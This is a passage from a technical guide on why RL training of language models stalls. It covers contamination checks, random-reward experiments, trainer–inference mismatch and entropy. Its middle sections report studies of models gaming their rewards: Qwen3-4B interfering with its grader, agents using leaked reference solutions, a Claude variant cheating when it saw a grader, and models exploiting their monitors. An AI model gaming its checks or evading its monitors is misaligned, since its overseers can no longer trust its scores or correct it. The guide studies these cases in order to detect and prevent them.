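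The gap may be small because the items in the two sets are alike. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Math's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the close similarity between parts of MATH. But RL may explain the small gap as much as this similarity does, because the reward only scores the model's own answer. On MATH, training on a tenth of the training set raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 73.6%, almost as high as training on the whole set did. If RL mostly draws out skills the model already has, the choice of practice problems will matter little, and the gap will be small even when the two sets differ.

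The SFT columns don't resolve this. Training on the test answers left the model below its starting score on MATH and GSM8K, so the SFT scores can't be an upper limit on what memorisation could achieve. For HeadQA, the paper reports identical scores for the starting models and the test-trained SFT models at both sizes, which looks like a copying error.

The experiment therefore doesn't demonstrate leakage, but it does show that a benchmark's own test split is a poor check on whether RL has taught the model anything broader. Chen and colleagues trained on 2,000 closely related problems and tested on problems at increasing distance from them. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the nearest fifth of the test problems and lost 2.5 on the farthest. Each group had only 80 problems, so the loss is just two problems, but the gains shrank steadily enough across the groups in between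 to justify adding a test from a different source.

### Comparing with fresh items

The most direct check is to test the model on items written after its training data was collected. If a model gains ten points on an old test and two on a fresh one of equal difficulty, most of the gain on the old test is suspect. Comparing gains is safer than comparing absolute scores, because the fresh items may be harder.

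DeepScaleR, the model whose improvement held up under careful re-evaluation in the previous section, scored 6.7 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. It could have memorized the older problems, or the newer ones could be harder. But its starting model had a similar gap of 6.4 points, and training added about eight points on both tests, so memorization of the 2024 answers can't account for the gain.

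Even gains can mislead when the old and fresh problems differ in difficulty, because a model may improve on moderate problems while the fresh ones remain too hard for it. One way to match the two sets is to give both to people, or to an older model that has seen neither, and adjust the sets until the scores agree. Altered versions of old problems rarely match the originals in difficulty. Chen and colleagues rewrote MATH problems around false rules, such as a different order of arithmetic operations, and their RL-trained 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. That drop doesn't measure leakage, because overriding a familiar rule is harder than applying it.

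Both sides of the comparison also need the same sampling budget. A model that solves each problem with probability 0.3 scores 30% with one attempt but 83% if it gets five attempts and needs only one correct answer. Tu and colleagues re-evaluated published RL models with one verifier, matched settings and an average over 32 single attempts. Eight of the 14 scores were lower than reported and six were higher. Open-RS3 dropped from 46.7% to 30.9% on AIME 2024 and STILL-3 from 39.3% to 31.5%, while Polaris-7B rose from 89.0% to 93.6% on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition. The original figures used various metrics and settings, so the changes measure how sensitive scores are to evaluation choices rather than how much RL improved each model.

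A clean result from any of these methods supports only a narrow conclusion. A text search that finds no matches can miss paraphrases, and a model's failure to complete a test item doesn't rule out a leak whose effects have yet to appear. A membership test with an AUC near 0.7 misses most leaks when its threshold is set to keep false alarms tolerable. Equal gains on old and fresh items are the strongest evidence against contamination, because they reflect its effect on the score rather than whether the text was in the training data. Even then, the model may have learned a narrower skill that both tests share instead of the one its developers wanted.

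### The dispute over random rewards

The coin-flip experiment described earlier is part of a dispute that began in 2025, when Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improved under random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

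GRPO's limit on the importance ratio may be part of the explanation. Under a random reward, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel out on average while it stays near its old value. With a limit of 20%, GRPO ignores upward pushes once the probability has risen by a fifth, and downward pushes once it has fallen by a fifth. But a token that starts at 0.85 can't rise by a fifth, since that would take it to 1.02. It can only hit the lower limit, where the remaining pushes are upward. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely.

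Shao and colleagues argued that this strengthens Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Wu and colleagues argue that it strengthens memorised answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorisation. Wu and colleagues' main evidence is that random rewards brought no reliable gain on newly generated arithmetic. This fits their view but doesn't prove it, because a model might have habits that help with competition problems but not with long sums that have decimal answers.

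Other experiments suggest that leaked answers don't explain every gain. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random and other uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never reasoned in code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Some runs with OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 still improved. Such prompts can't trigger recall of any particular test item, so the training must have made some existing ability easier to use. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that random rewards act mainly by changing the policy's entropy.

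*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and limits on the update. Memorisation probably contributes to Qwen's gains on MATH-500, given how much of the test it can recite, but results on other models suggest it isn't the only cause. A short control run with random rewards is useful even while the question is unsettled, because it shows how far a score can rise when the reward carries no information. In the original experiment, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random rewards did, and only this difference could reflect learning from the reward.

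## Is the model gaming the reward?

Even when the evaluation is clean and well built, a run can stall because the policy is gaming the reward. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because RL reinforces high-scoring rollouts regardless of how the policy got the score. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, bases its "behavioral selection model" on this principle. In that model, training favours a pattern to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was initially. The role of initial likelihood fits the *Countdown-Code* result above, where more examples of gaming in the SFT data led to earlier gaming in RL.

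### How a rare exploit spreads

*Steering RL Training* describes experiments in which one exploit grew from nearly absent to dominant. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They deliberately left a flaw in the environment that let a solution interfere with the procedure that graded it. The prompt named that procedure but didn't tell the model that it could interfere with it. The researchers counted a rollout as gaming if it failed the real tests and passed only because it interfered with the grading.

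Before training, the model gamed or tried to game the grader in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, gaming rollouts outnumbered correct ones within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the trained models gamed about 79% of the evaluation problems. On another 14%, they solved the problem but still tried to interfere with the grader. Models trained on the same problems without the flaw gamed almost none, so the flaw caused the gaming, not RL on code in general.

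The GRPO advantage helps explain how such a rare behaviour could take over. Each prompt had 16 rollouts. Suppose 15 honest attempts at a hard problem fail and one gaming attempt passes. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the gaming rollout gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each honest failure about −0.26. If the 15 honest attempts had also passed, all the rewards would have been equal and the gaming rollout would have had an advantage of zero. The pressure to game is therefore strongest on problems the model can't solve honestly, and adding harder prompts to revive a flat run can increase it. With 256 rollouts per step, a rate of 0.09% gives roughly one gaming attempt every four steps, which is often enough for training to reinforce it.

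### Where the reward and the task come apart

In the Qwen experiment, the grader was at fault. The tests were sound, and running them where the solution couldn't reach them would have given the right reward. Faults like this usually take little work to fix, though they can be hard to find.

A learned reward model often has no single hole to close. It is a network that developers train, usually on people's comparisons of outputs, to predict how good an output is. Its predictions contain errors, and selecting the outputs with the highest predictions also selects the errors that happen to be flattering. Suppose the predicted score $r$ is the true quality $q$ plus an independent error, that both follow normal curves centred on zero, and that their standard deviations are $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. The expected quality of an output with score $r$ is then

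$$E[q \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, r$$

If quality and the reward model's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 100 outputs has an average score of about 3.5, but only half of that, about 1.8, is quality. Training also moves the policy towards outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, where its errors are likely to be larger. If the error's standard deviation, $\sigma_e$, rises to 3, the average score of the best of 100 more than doubles to about 7.9, but its quality falls to about 0.8. A KL penalty slows this drift but doesn't correct the reward model. True answers do correct it, which may be why having them for 1% of prompts was enough to prevent the collapse in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*.

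Surface features of a model's outputs, such as length and format, can change during training even when the grader makes no mistakes. Some of this happens because the reward directly includes those features. The Qwen runs, for instance, included a small reward for putting code in the correct kind of block. A policy can get a format reward on problems it fails to solve, so the total reward can rise early in training with no gain in coding. Plotting each part of the reward separately makes this obvious.

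Length can also rise because correct answers happen to be longer. Suppose 40 of 100 rollouts are correct, and 30 of those are long, while 20 of the 60 wrong ones are long. An update makes every correct rollout 15% more probable and every wrong one 10% less probable. The share of long answers rises from 50% to $0.30 \times 1.15 + 0.20 \times 0.90 = 52.5\%$, although the reward doesn't depend on length. If later updates also treat all correct answers alike, the share can't go above 75%, the share of long answers among the correct ones. Growth well beyond that would suggest that something is rewarding length itself.

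### Measuring the pressure on a behaviour

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, turned this kind of arithmetic into a general formula. They call any measurable property of a prompt and its output a trait, and give each output $a$ to prompt $x$ a trait score $s(x,a)$, such as 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The trait level $T_t$ is the average score under the policy at step $t$. The weight $\omega_t(x,a)$ is the probability of that output after the update divided by its probability before, so an output that becomes 15% more likely has a weight of 1.15. The change in the trait level is then

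$$\Delta T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + E[\omega_t\, \Delta s_t]$$

with both terms averaged over the policy before the update. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. The first term measures selection. It is positive when the update favours outputs that have more of the trait, and in the length example it is $0.525 - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.025$, which is the 2.5-point rise. The second term covers changes in the score of the same output, $\Delta s_t$. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, because a long answer is long whichever checkpoint wrote it. It matters for traits that researchers read from a model's internal activations, since training can change how the model represents them.

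Soubki and colleagues use "hitchhiking" for a trait that selection changes even though the reward doesn't target it. To test the formula, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The trait was deference to the suggestion. To measure it, they used two versions of 512 fixed questions, each suggesting a different wrong answer, and compared how often the model chose one of those answers when the prompt suggested it and when the prompt suggested the other.

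In runs where the suggestion was right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. Each example has four options, so a model that copies a suggestion with 50% accuracy gets twice the reward of one that guesses. The estimated covariances, summed over 100 updates, closely matched the directly measured change in deference across three seeds per condition.

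This experiment also shows a weakness of ordinary held-out tests. If the held-out questions had come with suggestions as reliable as those in training, copying them would have raised the held-out score too, even though the grader was accurate throughout. Only a test whose suggestions did not reliably match the right answers could reveal the shortcut.

The formula is an identity, so the experiment tests only whether a modest sample of outputs can estimate it accurately. The conditions were favourable because the prompts asked for a single letter. A long output's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If 1,000 tokens each become 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000, and a few such outputs can dominate the estimate. The covariance also can't be computed until after the update, because it depends on the new policy's probabilities. It is useful for diagnosis because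 it can be computed for many suspected traits on the same saved rollouts, and it may show which of them training is favouring while they are still uncommon.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) pursues the same aim with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo developed it with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and another safety organisation, and the researchers checked it on several RL pipelines and models. They want to find out which pressures produce misaligned traits, so that developers can remove the cause instead of training against the symptom. This would also help someone with a stalled run, because the rate of gaming can fall while the incentive to game remains.

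### When the reward rises and an independent check doesn't

One warning sign that doesn't require knowing which trait to measure is a training reward that keeps rising while an independent check or held-out score doesn't. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi et al., 2026) uses this "train–eval decoupling" to identify reward gaming. It is one of four measurements meant to separate failures that look alike on a reward curve. The other three check for groups with no useful differences in reward, a policy that has become too concentrated, and unstable training dynamics.

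Their mathematical model also shows why the reward curve can't do this job alone. It reduces the whole policy to one number, its expected reward $p$. In the simplest case, $p$ approaches a plateau $p^*$ from its starting value $p_0$ at a rate $\lambda$:

$$p(t) = p^* - (p^* - p_0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

A fuller version that allows for a slow start fitted the training rewards of three models well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.91. But $p$ is the average reward, including any reward gained by gaming, so a smooth approach to a plateau is no evidence against gaming. A curve that levels off and then climbs again is worth investigating, because the second rise could come from a newly found exploit or a newly learned skill.

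The coupling ratio is the held-out gain divided by the training gain over the same steps. If the training pass rate rises from 40% to 60% over the first 100 steps while the held-out score rises from 35% to 47%, the ratio is 12/20, or 0.6. If the training pass rate then rises to 75% over the next 100 steps while the held-out score slips to 46%, the ratio falls to about −0.07. A healthy run doesn't need a ratio near 1, because the held-out tasks may be harder or less like the training prompts. It is usually best to compare the ratio with earlier stretches of the same run, or with a successful earlier run on the same data.

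The ratio becomes unreliable as the training reward approaches its ceiling, because the training gain is then small. If the held-out gain has a standard error of 2 points, a training gain of 15 points gives the ratio a standard error of about 0.13, ignoring noise in the reward. With a training gain of 1 point, the standard error is 2 and the 95% interval extends almost 4 in each direction, so a low ratio means very little. Verma's search agent had the same problem without being near a ceiling, because its training score hardly moved. The fall in its held-out accuracy was the informative number, and dividing it by such a small change in training score would have obscured it.

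### Overfitting produces the same gap

A policy that trains many times on a small set of prompts may learn to solve those problems in ways that don't carry over to others. The training reward then rises while the held-out score doesn't, even though the policy isn't gaming the reward. A mismatched chat template at evaluation, described earlier, also produces this pattern. So a low coupling ratio shows that reward and held-out performance have diverged, but it doesn't identify the cause.

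Two further measurements help distinguish gaming from overfitting. The first applies the independent check to the training rollouts. An overfitted policy does solve its training problems, so a reliable check will mostly agree with the reward. If the policy is gaming the reward, the two will disagree on prompts where the reward is high. The second applies the training reward to new prompts. An overfitted policy scores poorly on them, but a policy with a general exploit keeps scoring well. The Qwen models had such an exploit and gamed most of the evaluation problems, even though these referred to the grading procedure by a name chosen at random from ten.

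The second measurement can mislead if the exploit works only on particular items, as when a program stores the expected answers to a few known tests. That policy would also lose its reward on new prompts, so it would look overfitted. Checking the training rollouts is therefore more reliable.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* shows how common a gap between public and held-back scores can be, though the results leave much open to interpretation. The study tested three frontier models in five agent configurations. The agents repeatedly revised a piece of code in response to scores on public evaluations, and the researchers then scored the code on held-back tasks. On KernelBench, which covers programs for graphics processors, the public score improved without any gain on the held-back tasks in 73.8% of optimisations. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm design problems, this happened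 in 46.8% of optimisations. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100.

These agents were changing code, not their own weights, so selection on an imperfect score can produce the gap without RL. But the study counts every public gain without a real one as reward hacking. That would include code that an agent had tuned too closely to the public cases without exploiting a flaw, and it might include lucky measurements. Both become more likely with more steps, so the rise from 26.4% to 57.8% shows that longer optimisation on the public score was often wasted, but not that the agents increasingly exploited flaws.

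The researchers also tried prompting the agents to criticise their own work, either at random times or after a large jump in the public score. This lowered the rate on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 points in some cases. On ALE-Bench it did not consistently lower the rate, and in some settings it raised it.

### Reading the rollouts

Someone has to read what the policy wrote to find out what produced the gap. *EvilGenie* (2025) supports this for coding tasks. It gave agents programming problems in an environment that was easy to game and compared three ways of detecting gaming: held-out tests, a language model that judged the outputs, and a check for edits to the test files. It verified these methods against human review. The language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. The limit to unambiguous cases matters because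 the difficult cases in a real run are often those where a crude shortcut and a legitimate simplification look alike.

The number of rollouts to read depends on how common the gaming is. If a share $g$ of them are gaming, a random sample of $n$ contains none with probability $(1-g)^n$. A sample of 30 will miss gaming that occurs in 10% of rollouts only about 4% of the time, but gaming that occurs in 1% takes a sample of about 300 to catch with similar confidence. At 0.09%, the Qwen model's starting rate, it would take more than 3,000. Automated auditors can read that many, but a person has to choose which to read. The best ones to start with are high-scoring rollouts on prompts that the policy used to fail every time, since an exploit raises the reward most there. Rollouts from just before and just after a sudden rise in reward are also useful.

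Developers should keep looking for exploits after they find the first one. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Poolside, a company that trains coding models, describes an agent that found reference solutions in material left behind in the task files. The developers fixed this easily, but when they read more samples they found several further layers of gaming, some of which they couldn't stop by patching the benchmark alone. They also found similar behaviour in other companies' agents and models. Developers should therefore read a fresh sample of rollouts after each fix, because once the easiest exploit is gone, the next easiest becomes the most rewarding.

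The sample should also cover different kinds of task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst RL environments it could find. That model cheated readily on benchmarks, but it did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It misbehaved on those tests too when the prompt included a statement that its answer would be graded and the environment contained a visible grader. If other models learn gaming in the same way, a check that used only ordinary conversations could find no problem even though the policy games most of its training tasks.

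### Removing the incentive

The direct remedy is to fix the grader, but that requires knowing the flaw. The Qwen researchers also tested two measures that leave the flaw in place and use a monitor to flag gaming rollouts. One was a penalty on flagged rollouts, as large as the reward for a correct solution. The other was screening, which drops flagged rollouts from the update. With a perfect monitor, which had access to the real tests, the penalty reduced gaming to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%.

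The small amount of gaming that remained with screening is a case of hitchhiking. Screening removed the rollouts that gamed the reward successfully, but kept those that solved the problem and also tried to interfere with the grader. Those rollouts still earned the full reward, so attempts to interfere became more common, and some full gaming came with them. The penalty instead gave a gaming rollout a negative advantage whenever another rollout in its group had solved the problem, so training discouraged gaming.

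Neither measure reduced the models' real ability. On problems without the flaw, models trained with the perfect monitor solved more than models trained in an environment that never had the flaw. The difference was significant at the 1% level for both the penalty and screening. The researchers didn't expect this and offer only tentative explanations, such as a link between gaming and poor reasoning. Their significance test compared average scores problem by problem, pooled over three training seeds. This accounts for variation between problems but not fully for variation between runs, so more runs are needed to confirm the advantage over the clean environment. The drop in gaming from 79% to nearly nothing is much better established.

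Real projects rarely have a perfect monitor. When the researchers made theirs less accurate, it still reduced gaming, but penalizing honest solutions by mistake also made the model learn less about coding. Screening harmed coding less but let more gaming through. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, did better than its accuracy would suggest. It classified only 80% of rollouts correctly during training, yet gaming was 0% when the researchers combined it with the penalty. A monitor artificially degraded to 90% accuracy left an average of 15% gaming, and gaming came to dominate one of its runs. With three runs per setting, that one run could account for most of the difference. Some models also learned to exploit flaws in the monitors, so a monitor that feeds into the reward needs the same scrutiny as the original grader.

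They also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, then removing that instruction in the hope that the behaviour will stop too. This gave only modest protection, varied widely between runs and reduced performance.

Repairing the grader doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. If nearly every rollout still tries to interfere with the grader and the attempts no longer work, many groups will contain only failures, and the reward can go from rising falsely to staying flat. Returning to a checkpoint from before the gaming spread avoids this, if someone has read enough of that checkpoint's rollouts to know that they are free of gaming.

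The tasks also need checking before training resumes. If a problem has no legitimate solution, perhaps because its tests reject working code, a rollout can earn the reward only by gaming it or by luck. Removing these tasks removes the incentive to game them, which a better monitor could only counteract. The prompts with suspicious late successes are the first to examine.

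## Is the optimisation unstable?

A run with an accurate grader can still stall if its updates damage the policy or cancel out. Most of the evidence is in the probabilities of individual tokens, which need careful interpretation because two different programs compute them.

### Two ratios for one token

The inference engine writes the rollouts, and the trainer updates the weights. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effects of the two. Let $q$ be the probability the engine gave a token when it sampled it, $p$ the probability the trainer gives that token with the same weights, and $p'$ the trainer's probability after some updates. Then

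$$\frac{p'}{q} = \frac{p'}{p} \times \frac{p}{q}$$

The update ratio, $p'/p$, measures how much training has changed the token's probability. The mismatch ratio, $p/q$, measures how much the two programs' probabilities for the token differ, and it would be exactly 1 if both programs computed the same value.

Suppose the engine gave a token a probability of 0.50, the trainer gives it 0.40, and an update raises the trainer's probability to 0.50. The update ratio is 0.50/0.40 = 1.25, the mismatch ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, and their product is 1.0. Dividing the trainer's new probability by the engine's therefore gives 1.0, as if the update had changed nothing, while dividing it by the trainer's earlier probability shows the 25% increase.

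This affects clipping, GRPO's limit on the importance ratio. For a ratio $r$ and an advantage $A$, the objective for a token is

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. If the advantage is positive, a ratio of 1.25 is over the limit and the token adds nothing to the next update. At a ratio of 1.0, training would keep raising it.

Clipping also removes a token's influence only when the policy has already moved in the direction the advantage favours. If the engine gave a token a probability of 0.01 and the trainer gives it 0.4, dividing by the engine's probability gives a ratio of 40. When the advantage $A$ is negative, clipping doesn't limit this ratio. The formula keeps the full $40A$, so the token counts forty times as much as one with a ratio of 1.

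### Steps that are too large

An update that is too large changes the probabilities of many outputs, including some that weren't in the batch. The model then produces worse rollouts, which degrade later updates. The usual early signals are the gradient norm, which measures the size of the gradient, and the clipped share, which is the fraction of tokens over the clipping limit.

The clipped share can be low even when the steps are large, because the update ratio is 1 at the first update on each batch, whatever the learning rate. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) notes that with only one update per batch the ratio stays at 1, so clipping has no effect, and reports that this leads to collapse. Scoring a saved set of rollouts before and after an update shows more directly how far the probabilities moved.

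A learning rate can also be safe early in a run and too high later. Verma describes a "late collapse" in which runs trained normally for about 80 steps, then collapsed suddenly between steps 80 and 200. The learning rate stayed constant during these runs while entropy fell. The fix was to lower the learning rate gradually and stop the run if entropy fell below a floor. Lowering the learning rate might also help by limiting the mismatch between trainer and engine. *Beyond Precision* found that this mismatch grows during training, and that halving the learning rate at intervals kept it at a safe level. So if a lower learning rate stabilises a run, the original fault may still have been the mismatch.

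A failure at the first step is more likely to come from a wrong setting or a bug. Verma's example uses GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one length-adjusted ratio for the whole output and clips it at about 0.0003 to 0.0004 from 1. Reusing GRPO's limit of 0.2 gave an invalid loss and a gradient norm of about a million on step one. The wide limit effectively turns clipping off, but something else was probably wrong too, because the ratio starts at 1 and the lack of clipping alone doesn't explain such a fast failure.

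### Stale rollouts

Generating rollouts is slow, so many systems make several updates on each batch or keep generating with an older policy while the trainer works. The policy being trained then differs from the one that produced the rollouts. As a result, more tokens exceed the clipping limit and stop contributing to the gradient, and the importance weights on the rest are less accurate. This can slow progress well before training collapses.

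Long outputs make this worse. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) treats the token-by-token objective as a first-order approximation to the reward of the whole output. The exact correction for an output is the product of its token ratios, while the approximation is 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is close, at 1.1. If each has a ratio of 1.001, the product is 2.72 but the approximation is only 2. The approximation can therefore be poor even when every token's ratio is far inside the clipping limit.

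Staleness and mismatch are easy to tell apart if the logs record the two ratios separately. Mismatch is present before the first update on a fresh batch, while the effect of staleness grows with each update after the rollouts were generated. Plotting the spread of the update ratio against the age of the rollouts shows how much of the instability comes from reusing them.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* also reports that once training was stable, long runs from the same base model ended at similar performance, even with different amounts of stale data. So if several stable recipes level off at the same score, instability is unlikely to explain the plateau.

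### When the trainer and the engine disagree

The engine and the trainer can load identical weights and still compute different probabilities. Computers round each result when they add numbers, so the order of addition affects the total, and that order can change with the software or the batch size. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* gives an example from an AIME solution. After "The problem states", the engine's most likely next token was "that", while the trainer's was a colon and a line break. The average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest in a batch could reach about 1.0, which means the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

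The paper's mismatch-free system runs on an engine called VeXact. With the widely used vLLM engine, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same recipe reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. The main experiments used only mathematics, but the comparison is strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse.

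They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using each of the two possible denominators. VeXact kept the training reward at around 0.93. When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, then fell to nearly zero after step 1665. When the trainer used the engine's recorded probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact also did better in runs with two other seeds.

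Standard monitoring would have missed the start of the first failure. With recomputed probabilities, the estimated KL divergence between the updated and old policies stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. The gradient norm spiked even later. The KL estimate used only the trainer's probabilities, so it couldn't measure the mismatch between the trainer and the engine.

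Using the engine's probabilities doesn't solve the problem either, because the gradient still comes from the trainer's version of the policy, and improving that version may not improve the one that generates the rollouts. In the first ten steps of one test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

Yu and colleagues explain why a few tokens account for so much of the mismatch. Let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between the log-odds that the trainer and the engine give a token, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The mismatch ratio is then

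$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

If $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 2, a token to which the trainer gives a probability of 0.1 has a mismatch ratio of 1.9, while one at 0.99 has a ratio of 1.01. In the models measured, the spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on the token's probability. A run that produces more unlikely tokens can therefore show wider tails in the ratio even if the numerical disagreement hasn't grown. Plotting $\varepsilon$ as well as the ratio distinguishes a rise in unlikely tokens from a rise in numerical disagreement.

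Multiplying each token's contribution by its mismatch ratio corrects the bias in principle, but a few very large ratios can then dominate the update, so most methods cap the ratio or drop the affected tokens. In the VeXact experiments, combining a cap on each token's ratio with rejection of outputs that had a large total mismatch came close to the mismatch-free run. Weaker measures may only delay the instability. *LongCat-Next* reports that some attempted fixes postponed its surge in entropy by a few steps, and that only strict filtering of the affected data prevented it.

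Some teams increase the mismatch by running the engine at lower numerical precision to save memory or time. Verma compared a 4-bit version of a model with the full-precision one and found that 18.6% of token ratios fell outside 0.8–1.2. Verma concludes that the trainer silently clips almost one token in five, but this is probably too high. The trainer clips a token only when the ratio is above 1.2 and the advantage is positive, or the ratio is below 0.8 and the advantage is negative. If the numerical error is unrelated to the advantage, about half of the tokens outside the range meet these conditions, or 9% of all tokens. The other half stay in the update with the wrong weight. A trainer that recomputes the old probabilities would clip no tokens because of the mismatch, but would leave all of it uncorrected. The 4-bit engine was also about 5% slower in Verma's test.

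### Changing experts in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The choice is all-or-nothing, so a rounding difference too small to matter elsewhere can send a token to a different expert, which affects every later layer. Yu and colleagues found that extreme mismatches between the trainer and the engine became more common as the two chose different experts in more layers. Training also changes the router, so the same token may go to different experts after an update.

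In mixture-of-experts models, about 10% of experts change in each step, according to Verma's catalogue. The largest ratios then grow, the clipped share approaches 1, and the gradient spikes until the loss becomes invalid, usually within 50 steps. However, the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in the VeXact comparison improved for 280 steps with an ordinary engine. Verma notes that GRPO can stay stable on such models at a low learning rate but recommends GSPO as the safer default, because it uses one ratio for the whole output, which is less sensitive to a few rerouted tokens.

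The sources disagree about routing replay, which records the experts chosen earlier and makes the trainer reuse them. Verma says that it doesn't fix the problem, while *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* found that it stabilises training. *PR2* (2026) suggests that recorded routes go stale as the router changes, which may explain the disagreement, since replay could then work with fresh rollouts and fail with old ones. There are also several versions of replay, so if one fails, routing could still be the cause.

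### Objective-level hacking

Rounding explains why a mismatch exists but not why it grows, since the engine receives the new weights after every update. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, a poster at ICML, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. They argue that the training procedure gives some tokens too much or too little credit, and that this adds an unintended goal to the objective. If $X_{i,t}$ is the intended contribution of token $t$ in rollout $i$, and $\varphi_{i,t}$ is the extra weight the procedure puts on it, the unintended part is

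$$\Delta J = E\Big[\sum_{i,t} X_{i,t}\,(\varphi_{i,t} - 1)\Big]$$

If unlikely tokens count three times as much as others, the policy can raise the objective by using more of them in correct answers and fewer in wrong ones, without getting any more answers right. A mismatch between trainer and engine also changes the token weights, as does clipping, which sets some of them to zero.

Dong and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which they trained on mathematics with 2,048 rollouts per step and four updates per batch. They measured mismatch by the standard deviation of the mismatch ratio across tokens. Correcting the weights with a capped ratio slowed the growth of the mismatch and improved validation scores, but did not change the underlying numerical differences. Tighter clipping made the mismatch grow faster. With the lower limit fixed at 0.2,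 they tried upper limits of 0.2, 0.24 and 0.28, and growth was fastest at 0.2. The mismatch did not grow this way with GSPO.

Comparing three clipping settings can show only a correlation, so a further experiment deliberately changed the token weights in a stable GSPO run. When the weights of tokens with a probability below 0.1 were multiplied by 1.2, 2 or 3, the mismatch grew, faster for larger multipliers, and the model's performance fell. Reducing the weights of unlikely tokens had a similar effect. Random weights that averaged 1 did not, which suggests that the harm comes from a consistent bias rather than noise.

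These interventions are good evidence that biased token weights can make the mismatch grow. They don't show how much of the growth in an ordinary run comes from clipping, and Dong and colleagues say that other mechanisms may contribute. Over the same number of updates, the mismatch rose by about 2% in a dense model (one without separate experts) and 88% in the mixture-of-experts model, though the two runs also used different training data.

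In objective-level hacking, unlike reward gaming, the grader scores every rollout correctly. Scores from an independent check would match the reward, and both would fall as the policy deteriorated. The fault is in how the update converts correct rewards into token weights, so changing the grader would not fix it.

### Entropy collapse and explosion

RL tends to reduce entropy, because making a likely token more likely concentrates the distribution. If a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.33. Raising the first to 0.99 cuts it to 0.06, while raising the second to 0.2 increases it to 0.50. Entropy therefore falls when training mostly rewards tokens the policy already prefers. If entropy falls far enough, GRPO has no differences between rollouts to learn from.

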